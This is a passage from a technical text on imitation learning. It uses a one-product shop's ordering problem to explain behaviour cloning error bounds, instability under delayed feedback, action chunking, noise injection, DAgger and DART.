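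### Counting spoiled episodes instead of wrong decisions

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a sharper result for the easy regime, for clones that output a probability for every possible action. Training minimises the *log-loss*, the sum of $-\log\pi(a_t^*\mid x_t)$ over the record, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. In the shop, such a clone would assign a probability to each whole-number order instead of predicting one quantity by least squares.

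With $n$ expert episodes, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's loss satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is now the expected total reward, $R$ the largest possible total reward in an episode and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the family. The horizon $T$ doesn't appear. The conditions are:

- The family $\Pi$ contains the expert.
- The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$. If each period can contribute up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon.
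- The size of the family doesn't grow with the horizon. One network for all periods meets this condition, but a separate policy for each period doesn't, and the quadratic growth then returns.
- The expert is deterministic. For a random expert the loss generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.
- The $n$ episodes are independent runs of the expert in the same environment that the clone will face.

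The proof treats each episode as a whole. The probability of a recorded episode under a candidate policy is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so minimising the log-loss picks the policy under which the recorded episodes are most likely. This estimates the distribution of episodes under the demand law that produced the record. A standard result on maximum likelihood bounds the probability $\rho$ that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere in an episode at about $8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. That probability is the same whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions, because an episode without disagreement unfolds identically in both cases. For this to hold, the transition law must again be the same in both cases. An episode with a disagreement loses at most $R$,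 so the total loss is at most $R\rho$.

The older argument bounds $\rho$ indirectly, by bounding the average error per decision, which shrinks like $\log|\Pi|/n$, and multiplying by $T$ to cover a whole episode. Log-loss training controls the error over the whole episode directly, which avoids the factor of $T$. Ross and Bagnell's inequality remains correct, and a clone with $\epsilon=0.01$ can still lose 9 periods out of 30. But making such a clone unlikely takes less data than the older argument implies.

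The guarantee is still loose in practice. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, it limits the loss to 8.5% of $R$. Recording that many 30-day episodes for one product would take 82 years. Observing 1,000 products for the same month would be faster, but the episodes would be far from independent.

Foster and colleagues varied the episode length in four tasks. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the clone's loss relative to the expert stayed about the same as episodes got longer. In a task that required closing open brackets in the right order, the loss grew. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences, which breaks the condition on the family's size.

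This result requires the family to contain the expert, so whether it applies depends on which expert is cloned. If a clone of the clairvoyant expert always orders 20, it disagrees with the expert in about 91% of periods, because future demand is rarely exactly 20. Neither this theorem nor the quadratic bound then gives a useful limit. A many-futures expert avoids this problem, but if it draws new samples at every decision, its labels are partly random and the slower rate applies. Fixing the samples for a given observation, or drawing enough of them that the best order no longer varies, would restore the faster rate.

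### What the work of 2025 and 2026 changes

Experts also make slips, and a designer usually wants the clone to copy the planner's intentions without them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who takes a stray action with probability $\eta$ at each decision. If the learner has only recorded episodes, the number it needs to match the slip-free expert must in the worst case grow like $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. For $T=30$, this factor is about 5 at a slip rate of 5% and about 1,260 at 20%. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in states it reaches itself, the requirement grows only polynomially with $T$.

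This worst case probably overstates the problem for inventory control, where the order placed after a mistake is still informative. If a planner under-orders by 15 units one day and restores the inventory position to 70 the next, the data include a correction that a flawless expert would never need to make. That one correction is enough to rule out the policy "order what customers took last period".

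*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the errors these bounds depend on cannot feasibly be made small when actions vary continuously, and that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon. The quadratic bound counts a clone as wrong if it predicts 19.8 units where the expert ordered 20, however little the difference costs. Rounding to whole units helps only if the clone then usually matches the expert's order exactly.

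### Where the proofs depend on unchanged demand

All three proofs compare the clone with an expert facing the same demand law, so they no longer apply when that law changes. If mean demand rises from 20 to 30, even a clone that has made no mistake starts a typical period at a position of 40. That position is now about nine times as common as in the record, though the constant $C$ could still account for this ratio. The recorded orders are a greater problem, because they are based on a target of 70 when the target should now be 102.

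A perfect copy of the old rule has $\epsilon=0$, so these bounds all give it zero loss on the old demand. After the change, it orders the wrong amount in every period, and its cost settles at about 180 per period, compared with 17 for the recomputed rule. No bound that depends on $\epsilon$ alone could have predicted this, because $\epsilon$ measures agreement with the old expert in the states reached under the old demand.

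The bounds don't predict failure either. The same perfect copy still orders the right amount after the builder's one-time purchase, although its training record contains no position that low. A more flexible network with the same $\epsilon$ might order almost anything at that position.

The theorems allow demand to change over time, as long as the changes follow the same law in training and in use. Foster and colleagues let the transition law differ from period to period, so a December peak is not a problem if the training episodes contain December peaks and the clone can observe the date. If demand changes in a way the training data doesn't cover, the designer needs to measure the error rate again, using states from the new demand and labels from an expert recomputed for it.

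## Feedback and delay: when small ordering errors grow exponentially

In the examples so far, the effect of a wrong order either disappeared at the next order or left a permanent gap. A clone's corrections can also make the gap larger each time. The quadratic bound isn't useful here, because a clone whose orders are all slightly wrong has an error rate $\epsilon$ close to 1.

Under the order-up-to rule, the shop closes each period with 10 units on average, counting backlog as negative stock. Every morning, a clone that looks only at closing stock compares last night's level with 10 and orders 20 plus the whole shortfall, ignoring the two orders already on the way. Then the builder buys 40 extra units, and closing stock falls to −30.

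The next morning the clone orders 60. That order takes two periods to arrive, so the closing stock is still −30 on the following two mornings, and the clone orders 60 again each time. It has ordered the missing 40 units three times, so stock overshoots by 80. The clone then orders nothing until the surplus is nearly gone. By then too little is on the way, and stock falls back to −30. If demand stays at exactly 20, the cycle repeats every 11 periods forever, at an average cost of 97 per period. A clone that follows the order-up-to rule orders 60 once, and then its cost returns to 10.

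### When a disturbance dies out

In control theory, the study of systems governed by feedback, a system is *stable* if the effect of a disturbance dies out. To make this precise, we ignore randomness, write the next state as $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)$, and compare two runs that start in different states $x_1$ and $x_1'$.

A system is *open-loop* stable if the two runs converge when both follow the same list of actions, fixed in advance. For some constants $C\ge 1$ and $\rho<1$,

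$$\|x_t-x_t'\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x_1'\|.$$

*Closed-loop* stability means that the same inequality holds when a policy chooses the actions in both runs, so that the system moves by

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\pi(x_t)\big).$$

*Incremental* stability also covers errors in the actions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, define it by

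$$\|x_t-x_t'\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x_1'\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|a_k-a_k'\|.$$

An action error made long ago therefore has almost no effect today. The definition applies to a system on its own or under a policy. With a policy, $a_k$ and $a_k'$ are errors added to the policy's actions.

The shop's stock isn't open-loop stable. If orders follow a fixed schedule, a surplus of 10 units stays at 10 units, which corresponds to $\rho=1$. Whether it goes away depends entirely on the ordering rule. With perishable goods, the surplus would shrink on its own because part of it would spoil.

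### The delay calculation

Let $e(t)$ be the difference between closing stock in period $t$ and its usual level of 10, and suppose the clone corrects a share $k$ of this difference. The order that arrives at the start of period $t+1$ left the shop two periods earlier, and the clone based it on the closing stock of period $t-2$. With demand at its average,

$$e(t+1)=e(t)-k\,e(t-2).$$

Trying a solution of the form $e(t)=\lambda^t$ gives $\lambda^3-\lambda^2+k=0$. Deviations die out if all three solutions for $\lambda$ have an absolute value below 1. As $k$ rises from zero, a pair of complex solutions reaches absolute value 1 at

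$$k=2\sin(\pi/10)\approx 0.62,$$

where stock swings up and down every ten periods without growing or shrinking. Above that value the swings grow. At $k=1$ the largest absolute value is 1.151, so deviations grow by about 15% per period, or 68-fold in 30 periods. A surplus of a single unit leads to a surplus of 4 after 10 periods, 14 after 19 and 49 after 28. The clone doesn't even have to make a mistake to start this, since any day on which demand differs from 20 will do.

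The growth stops because orders can't be negative. Once the surplus exceeds 20 units, the clone orders nothing and can't cut its orders further. In the builder's example, this keeps stock between 40 below and 80 above its usual level. The linear equation therefore shows whether a small deviation will grow, but not how large it will get.

A clone that uses the inventory position avoids the problem, because an order counts towards the position as soon as the shop places it. If the clone corrects a share $w$ of a deviation $p$ in the position, then $p(t+1)=(1-w)\,p(t)$. The deviation shrinks towards zero for any $w$ between 0 and 2, however long deliveries take.

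| What the clone reads | Share it corrects | A small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Closing stock | All of it | Grows 15% per period |
| Closing stock | One third | Shrinks 16% per period |
| Inventory position | All of it | Gone from the position at the next order |

The middle row shows what behaviour cloning would produce from the order-up-to expert. In that expert's record, closing stock is 70 minus the demand of the last three periods, and the order equals the most recent of those three demands. A least-squares line fitted to orders against closing stock therefore has $k=1/3$. The clone costs about 16 per period, compared with the expert's 14, so leaving out the orders on the way does surprisingly little harm. But the clone is only safe near the delay it was trained on. For a delay of $L$ periods, the limit on $k$ is $2\sin\big(\pi/(4L+2)\big)$. If deliveries start to take five periods,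 the limit drops to 0.28 and this clone becomes unstable.

An expert who neglects orders that have not yet arrived is more dangerous to copy. In 1989 John Sterman reported experiments with the beer distribution game, in which people manage stock in a simulated supply chain. The players gave too little weight to orders they had placed but not yet received. A controller cloned from such a planner would learn the same habit, and a low action error on held-out data would show only that it had copied the planner accurately.

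A planner can partly neglect pending orders without making the swings grow, though. Suppose the planner in this shop corrects the whole shortfall on the shelf but only a fraction $\beta$ of the shortfall in pending orders. The equation for $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda^3-(1-\beta)\lambda^2+(1-\beta)=0$, and deviations die out once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.29, although recovery is slower than when the planner corrects both shortfalls fully.

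### Exponential error with a stable expert

So far the trouble came from a rule that was itself unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even when the expert is good and the system is stable both on its own and under the expert. They construct a family of tasks in which some method can reduce the error on the expert's record to the order of $\epsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. But for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic clone, there is a task in the family where the execution error over $H$ steps is at least of the order of

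$$\min\big(1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\;c\big),$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the clone is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 4 for 30 steps and about 130 for 100. The result also covers clones that add the same random noise in every state. It doesn't matter how the learner uses the demonstrations, so reinforcement learning from the same record doesn't get around it.

The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart. The state has two coordinates, and near the origin the expert's record shows movement only in the second, so it contains no reaction to an error in the first. Each system is stable if left alone, so a clone that did nothing would be safe in both. Each system also has an expert that keeps it stable.

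But the clone has to copy the reactions that the record does show, and those reactions cancel a link between the two coordinates that kept the first coordinate stable in one of the systems. The clone must now supply its own correction, of strength $a$. For one choice of the constants, an error in the first coordinate is multiplied at each step by $1.5+a$ in the first system and by $-0.875+a$ in the second. The error shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is below −0.5 and in the second only if $a$ is above −0.125, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, $a\approx-0.31$, the error grows by about 19% per step in either system.

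The initial error arises in a separate region where half of the runs start. There, the expert follows a complicated function that $n$ demonstrations can't determine exactly, so the clone's first action is slightly wrong and pushes the first coordinate away from zero.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on a system built this way. As training went on, the clones' error on held-out expert data fell, but they controlled the system worse. Random actions did better than any of the clones because the system was stable on its own, which kept the effects of those actions from accumulating.

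The result does not apply to some unusual policies. Suppose a one-dimensional system follows $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+a_t$, where $\rho>1$ is known but the sign isn't. A smooth rule that uses only the current state behaves like $a=kx$ near zero, so the error grows for one of the two signs. A rule that alternates between the two possible corrections brings the error to zero within two steps. A rule with memory can determine the sign from the first move. Rules that jump abruptly between nearby states, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also succeed. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, then for some tasks with enough dimensions, error grows like $2^H$ under every policy.

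If the states in the expert's data are spread smoothly in every direction, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning also grows only in proportion to the horizon, rather than exponentially. The argument for exponential growth depends on the learner not knowing how the system works. A learner who knows $f$ can restrict the search to clones that keep the system stable, although this may take a lot of computation.

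### Whether this affects stock control

In stock control the designer usually does know $f$. For the one-product shop, the designer can check a clone by solving one cubic equation. For a large network with a neural policy, the designer can linearise the policy around typical states, or run it in a simulator and see whether a small disturbance fades. Ordinary behaviour cloning does not use $f$, so knowing it helps only if the designer carries out such a check.

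Random demand also helps. The shop's full state each morning is its closing stock and the two orders on the way. Under the order-up-to expert, the last three demands determine these three numbers, so the recorded states vary in every direction. The only linear rule that fits the record is to order 70 minus the sum of the stock and the two orders. Whole-number demand doesn't meet the theorem's condition of a smooth distribution, but it has much the same effect. If demand were exactly 20 every day, the record would contain one state repeated thousands of times, and the clone could learn nothing about corrections from it.

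The clairvoyant expert's record contains no surpluses or shortages, which is the kind of gap the two-system argument relies on. A flexible network trained on this record might end up with any value of $k$, including one above 0.62.

The dynamics can also be partly unknown, for example when suppliers sometimes ship late or send only part of an order, or when customers stay away after a stockout. A clone that is stable in the designer's simulator could then be unstable in the shop. Still, for a firm that records its pending orders, the exponential lower bound seems less of a concern than a human expert who forgets those orders or a delivery time that has changed.

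### Predicting several actions at once

A popular remedy in robotics is *action chunking*, in which the clone predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before it looks again. Looking less often can help the shelf-watching clone, even though it ignores new information in the meantime. If it corrected the shortfall only every third morning and ordered 20 on the mornings in between, each correction would arrive before it made the next, and it would never order the same missing units twice.

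Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents exponential growth if the system is open-loop stable. Within a chunk the clone doesn't react to its own errors, so it can't amplify them, and the system's stability shrinks them before the next observation. If the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the run, is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's record, however long the run is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof also assumes that the clone would be stable on some model of the system, which needn't be the true one.

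They tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. The 100 demonstrations came from a trained policy that reacted only to the current state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while training the clone to predict longer sequences mattered much less. In HalfCheetah, the running robot, which isn't open-loop stable, chunking ruined performance.

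Two papers from August 2026 dispute that stability is the main reason why chunking works. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They trained clones on human demonstrations, with 50 per task in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. The success rates below use the best chunk length or delay for each method:

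| Method | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunk of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an older observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, with the delay drawn at random each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90 the delayed policy did better than chunking, so committing to a sequence of actions can't explain the improvement there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation comes from a time when the clone had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. For smooth, deterministic systems, they show that the error of a clone using current observations can grow like $2^H$. For chunks or delays of $k$ steps, the bound is $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H=30$ and $k=10$, the first factor is about a billion and the second is 1,331.

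A fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to *implicit ensembling*. A clone that predicts chunks has learned to predict each action from many different delays, and using all of these delays averages out some of the errors. Drawing the delay at random at each step recovered nearly the full gain without carrying out any chunks. It also matched chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 trials per method. But at higher control rates of 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could not replace chunking.

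*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the benefit of action chunking to the expert's memory. A person who pauses before gripping an object knows how long the pause has lasted. A clone that receives only the last two camera images has no record of this, so it may pause forever or keep switching between plans. Committing to a chunk of several actions at once gets the clone through the pause.

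To test this, they wrote a program that demonstrates how to attach a leg to a table, using only what the clone can see. With 200 of these demonstrations, the clone did best when it chose a new action at every step. After they added hidden plans and pauses to the program, the clone did best with chunks of intermediate length. The same contrast between memoryless and human experts appeared in three other tasks. Giving the clone more history also removed the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden plans, clones that saw 12 to 20 past images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image clone, which carried out six at a time.

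Zeng and colleagues accept that compounding errors can matter. With only 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from chunking on Tool Hang because the dataset was so small, or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs could make even a memoryless expert look as if it had memory.

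The amount of data may also explain part of the disagreement between the two 2026 papers. Across the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between the gain from chunking and their measure of the expert's memory. But they trained their clones on 50 demonstrations per task, which is in the range where Zeng and colleagues would expect compounding errors to matter. Nobody has yet run all the comparisons on the same tasks while varying both the amount of data and the expert's memory.

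The memory explanation is the most useful one for the shop. If a planner uses the last two orders to decide but the clone's only input is the stock on the shelf, the planner's decisions look inconsistent in the clone's training data. Adding those orders to the clone's inputs solves this, and the clone can still make a decision every day.

Chunking and delay both make the clone perform worse here. A clone that copies the order-up-to expert in chunks of three would order up to 70 once and then order 20 twice, because it doesn't observe the demand in between. Its cost would be about 16 instead of 14, and it would react up to two periods late to a jump in demand. A clone with delayed observations would do far worse. The expert orders yesterday's demand, which an older observation doesn't contain, so the clone would learn to order 20 every day and never correct anything.

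### Noise and stability terms

If a system isn't open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert demonstrates. The system carries out a slightly altered action, but the record keeps the one the expert intended. The demonstrations then include the expert's recoveries. They prove that with a mix of ordinary and noisy demonstrations, the error grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided the system and the policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable. In HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as repeatedly asking the expert for corrections, but recording the altered actions as labels failed catastrophically at high noise levels.

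In the shop, changing one order and observing the expert's correction would be enough to rule out "order what customers took last period" as the expert's rule, just as a planner's own mistake can.

The designer can also put stability into the training objective. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, describe how small differences from the demonstrated states evolve by a matrix $A$, which depends on the system and the clone. In continuous time, these differences grow if any eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ of $A$ has a positive real part. Their method therefore adds a penalty for such eigenvalues to the usual cloning loss:

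$$\sum_{(x,y,a^*)}\Big[\|\pi_\theta(x,y)-a^*\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the robot's own state, $y$ is the state of its surroundings, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the designer doesn't know how the surroundings behave, the method penalises only the part of $A$ that concerns $x$ and a term for how strongly $y$ affects the robot's motion. The guarantee then assumes that the surroundings stay within a fixed distance of those in the training data.

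Ten people each spent about two and a half minutes teaching a robot arm to play a simple form of air hockey. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data, the stability-trained clones hit the puck more times in a row than ordinary clones. With all 20 minutes of pooled data, the two methods performed about equally. In simulated driving, stability training kept its advantage when the other car, which had always yielded during training, stopped yielding.

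In the shop, $x$ would be the stock and the orders on the way, and $y$ would be demand. Periods are discrete, so the penalty should apply to eigenvalues with an absolute value above 1. The term for $y$ would be harmful because it discourages the clone from responding to demand. Mehta and colleagues note the same conflict in air hockey, where a robot that ignores the puck is very stable. The shop can drop this term without losing stability, because orders don't affect demand. The eigenvalues of $A$ are therefore those of the stock part together with those of the demand part, and the clone's reaction to demand changes neither set.

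A stable clone can still settle at the wrong level. If mean demand rises to 30, the clone that orders up to 70 and the clone that corrects a third of the shortfall on the shelf will both settle at an average closing stock of −20. Both recover quickly from disturbances around that level, so a stability penalty does not correct this error.

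## Collecting expert labels on the states the clone reaches

The most direct way to prepare a clone for its own mistakes is to let it run and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They proved that the clone's loss then grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square, provided that the expert can recover from mistakes with little added loss.

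### The loop

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Let the expert control the system for a few episodes, and record its observations and actions.
2. Fit a clone to everything in the record.
3. Run new episodes under mixed control. At each decision in round $i$, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the clone acts.
4. Ask the expert for its action in every state of these episodes, including those where the clone acted, and add the answers to the record.
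5. Lower $\beta_i$ and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, let each round's clone run alone on fresh episodes and keep the best one.

The clone's actions help determine which states come up, but only the expert's actions are used as labels. Early clones can be so poor that they reach states a better clone would never reach, and letting the expert keep some control in the first rounds limits this. The simplest version sets $\beta_i$ to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

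In the one-product shop, one round of labeling can be enough to rule out "order what customers took last period", because that rule lets the position drift and the expert labels every position it reaches with an order of 70 minus the position.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert and a linear clone that steered from a small image. As in Bagnell's driving game, recording more laps by the human didn't help. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its record contained no example of standing right in front of one, and ordinary clones got stuck there. DAgger's clones got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those states with actions for getting free.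 These clones covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage, or 3,030 when $\beta_i$ halved every round, out of a full length of about 4,250.

### Why the loss grows only linearly

Let $\epsilon$ now be the average probability that the clone disagrees with the expert *in the states that the clone itself reaches*. As before, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert makes every later decision. Write $\pi_{1:t}$ for the policy under which the clone makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the others. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the clone, and the difference in cost between them is a sum of small steps:

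$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big].$$

The two policies in each bracket differ only at decision $t$, and both arrive there through the clone's earlier decisions. If the clone and the expert agree at that point, the costs are the same. If they disagree, the difference is at most $u$. Adding up the brackets gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le u\,T\,\epsilon .$$

In the shop, ordering 15 units too few adds about 43 to the cost if the next order repairs the mistake. A clone that makes this mistake in 1% of its own periods therefore adds about $43\times 30\times 0.01\approx 13$ to the expert's cost of 420 over 30 periods. In the earlier three-state example, one wrong turn leads to a bad state that no action can leave, so corrective labels can't help. There $u=30$, and the bound is still 9.

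This leaves the problem of finding a clone with a small $\epsilon$ on its own states, when refitting the clone also changes those states. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a game of online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy before seeing the data that will score it. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the prediction loss of a policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$. Suppose for now that the clone $\hat\pi_i$ has full control in that round. Refitting on all earlier rounds means choosing the policy that would have done best so far. For suitable losses, the average loss of the clones chosen this way approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

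$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)}_{\epsilon_N}+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0 .$$

Each term on the left is a clone's loss on the states that it reached itself. The best of these clones can't be worse than their average, so at least one has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on its own states. If the loss is also an upper bound on the probability of disagreement, the first inequality applies to this clone:

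$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,(\epsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

After a number of rounds that grows roughly like $uT$, the part due to $\gamma_N$ is no larger than a constant.

Mixed control adds a penalty term because the recorded states differ slightly from those the clone would reach on its own. The probability that the expert never takes control during an episode is $(1-\beta_i)^T$, so the two state distributions differ by at most $2T\beta_i$. The penalty vanishes as long as the average of the $\beta_i$ tends to zero.

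The guarantee applies to the best clone from all the rounds, and the last one may be worse. Finding the best one requires running each clone, because its error on the expert's states doesn't show how it behaves in states the expert didn't reach.

### What the guarantee requires

The expert must be available to label any state the clone reaches. This is possible when the expert is a program, but not when all that remains is the log of a planner who has left the firm. The deployment environment, or a simulator that behaves the same way, must also be available. Such a simulator is usually easy to build for stock control.

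A single policy must also be able to match the expert across all the rounds. If none can, $\epsilon_N$ stays large no matter how many rounds are run. That is why interactive labels closed only part of the gap for the clone of the clinic's clairvoyant expert.

The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) over the policies. This holds for a linear clone with a suitable penalty on its weights, but not generally for the weights of a neural network. The loss must also be at least 1 whenever the clone and the expert disagree. In the shop, a clone that rounds its prediction to whole units disagrees with the expert only if the prediction is off by at least half a unit, so four times the squared error meets this condition.

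With a limited number of episodes, the general version of the proof requires on the order of $T^2\log(1/\delta)$ episodes in total to bring the clone's error within about $1/T$ of the best achievable, with probability $1-\delta$. For 30 periods, $T^2$ alone is 900. The racing game took 15 laps, so the bound is a poor guide to how many rounds a designer should plan.

### Labels from the wrong demand level

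Every quantity in the proof is defined under the demand distribution used during the rounds. If mean demand is 20 throughout, DAgger teaches the clone how to recover from its own errors at that mean, but the labels don't show the right order when the mean is 30.

Expert labels collected before demand shifts can even reinforce the clone's error. When mean demand rises to 30, a clone that orders up to 70 starts a typical period with an inventory position of 40. Ordinary cloning has few examples at that position, but DAgger may have collected many, because the clone's bad orders during training led there too. Those labels are all orders of 30 units, which were correct under the old demand, but the correct order is now 62.

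Running the loop after the rise doesn't by itself solve this. If the expert is a program that still samples futures from the old demand law, it will keep giving labels based on a target of 70. If the designer recomputes the expert, the new labels use a target of 102, but the old ones remain in the record. If a clone with a single fixed target is fitted to nine old rounds and one new round of equal size, its target is $0.9\times70+0.1\times102=73.2$.

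The inequality with $\gamma_N$ still holds in this case, since it allows the loss to change arbitrarily from round to round. But no single target fits both sets of labels, so $\epsilon_N$ is large. The "best clone over the rounds" may also have been best only because demand was easy in its round.

### A new demand process in each round

Both problems have a remedy if the expert is a program and demand can be simulated. The designer varies the demand process during training and recomputes the expert each time:

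1. Draw a demand process from a chosen family, for example one with different levels, trends, seasons and jumps.
2. Solve the expert for this process. In the shop, this means recomputing the target. In a large network, it means sampling the expert's futures from the new process.
3. Run the current clone on demand from this process, with some expert control in the early rounds. Record the stock, the orders on the way and the recent demand.
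4. Label every recorded state with the expert from step 2.
5. Refit the clone on all rounds and repeat.
6. Test all the clones on the same fresh set of demand processes, and keep the one with the lowest execution cost.

The proof still holds if the choice of demand process counts as part of the environment, so that every round samples from the same family of processes. It then bounds the average loss over that family. The clone can still do badly on a process that makes up 5% of the draws without raising the average much, and the proof guarantees nothing for processes outside the family.

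Varying the process doesn't have to increase the number of expert queries. Gawas and colleagues could have drawn a new arrival law for each round in their clinic and kept the number of queries the same. But each law would then contribute fewer labels, and the clone would have more to learn.

The clone also has to be able to tell the processes apart. Suppose half the labels come from a mean demand of 20 and half from 30, and the clone can only learn a single target $S$, ordering $S$ minus the position. For each state, the squared error is $(S-70)^2$ or $(S-102)^2$, whatever the position. The fit therefore gives $S=86$, which is wrong at both levels:

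| Target | Cost at mean 20 | Cost at mean 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 at both levels | 14 | 180 | 97 |
| 86 at both levels | 26 | 57 | 41.5 |
| 98 at both levels | 38 | 19 | 28.5 |
| 70 at the low level, 102 at the high one | 14 | 17 | 15.5 |

The row for 98 gives the best single target when both levels are equally likely. At that target, the position covers three-period demand almost always at the low level and about 82% of the time at the high one, which averages just over the required 90%. So missing history accounts for only half of the clone's excess cost of 26 per period. The other half arises because the fit averages the labels of two experts that each know the level, and ignores that running short costs more than holding stock. The clairvoyant expert's clone lost its safety stock in the same way. If the clone can't observe enough history to identify the level, the expert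 should not know it either, and should plan against futures from both levels.

If its inputs include demand history, the clone can identify the demand level quite quickly. Guessing from one day's demand whether the mean is 20 or 30 is wrong about 16% of the time. The error rate falls to about 2% with four days of demand and about 0.4% with seven.

Those figures assume that the level stays constant over the window. If every training episode has constant demand, the best-fitting clone uses only the seven-day total. Three days after a jump from 20 to 30, that total averages 170, but the two levels are equally likely only when it reaches about 173, so more than half the time the clone still treats the old level as more likely. Training episodes that include jumps would teach it to give recent days more weight. The expert in those episodes must not know the date of a jump in advance, or its labels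 will include preparations that the clone cannot time.

A programmed expert can also label states that no run has reached. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, add small random changes to recorded states and query the expert at each altered state. In simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid body run, this needed far fewer expert episodes than ordinary cloning to reach a high score, and it also made DAgger more efficient. Keeping the original action for the altered state brought almost no benefit over ordinary cloning. In the shop, this would do harm by teaching the clone to place the same order whatever the position.

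Galashov and colleagues did not vary the task itself, but a designer could extend their method by altering the demand history and solving the expert again. The history and the label have to change together, because attaching a label based on 102 to a history that averages 20 a day would recreate the target of 86.

### Cheaper corrections

DAgger is expensive when the expert is a person, who has to label every state while someone else controls the system. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, keep the expert in control and use the kind of noise described earlier. Their contribution is a way to choose that noise. If $p_\pi$ is the distribution of the clone's episodes and $p_\psi$ that of the noisy expert's, and the loss per decision lies between 0 and 1, then the clone's total losses on the two differ by at most

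$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p_\pi,\,p_\psi)},$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a deterministic expert and no noise, this is infinite as soon as the clone takes an action that the expert never takes. DART therefore tries to match the noise to the clone's errors. For a single order quantity, the noise variance is the average squared difference between the clone's and the expert's orders, rescaled to a guess of the final clone's error. The designer fits a clone, updates the noise, collects more demonstrations and repeats.

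For a simulated humanoid, DART needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. Noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies with 80% less reward than the expert. In a grasping task with four human supervisors, DART's clones performed 62% better on average than ordinary ones. Laskey and colleagues note that noise doesn't help if the clone can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

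In the shop, noise of about 2 units per order would add roughly 3% to the expert's cost, a small increase in exchange for labels that show the clone how to correct its position. The designer has to choose the first noise level, though. A clone that has learned to order what customers took last period makes no errors on a noise-free record, so basing the noise on its errors would mean adding none.

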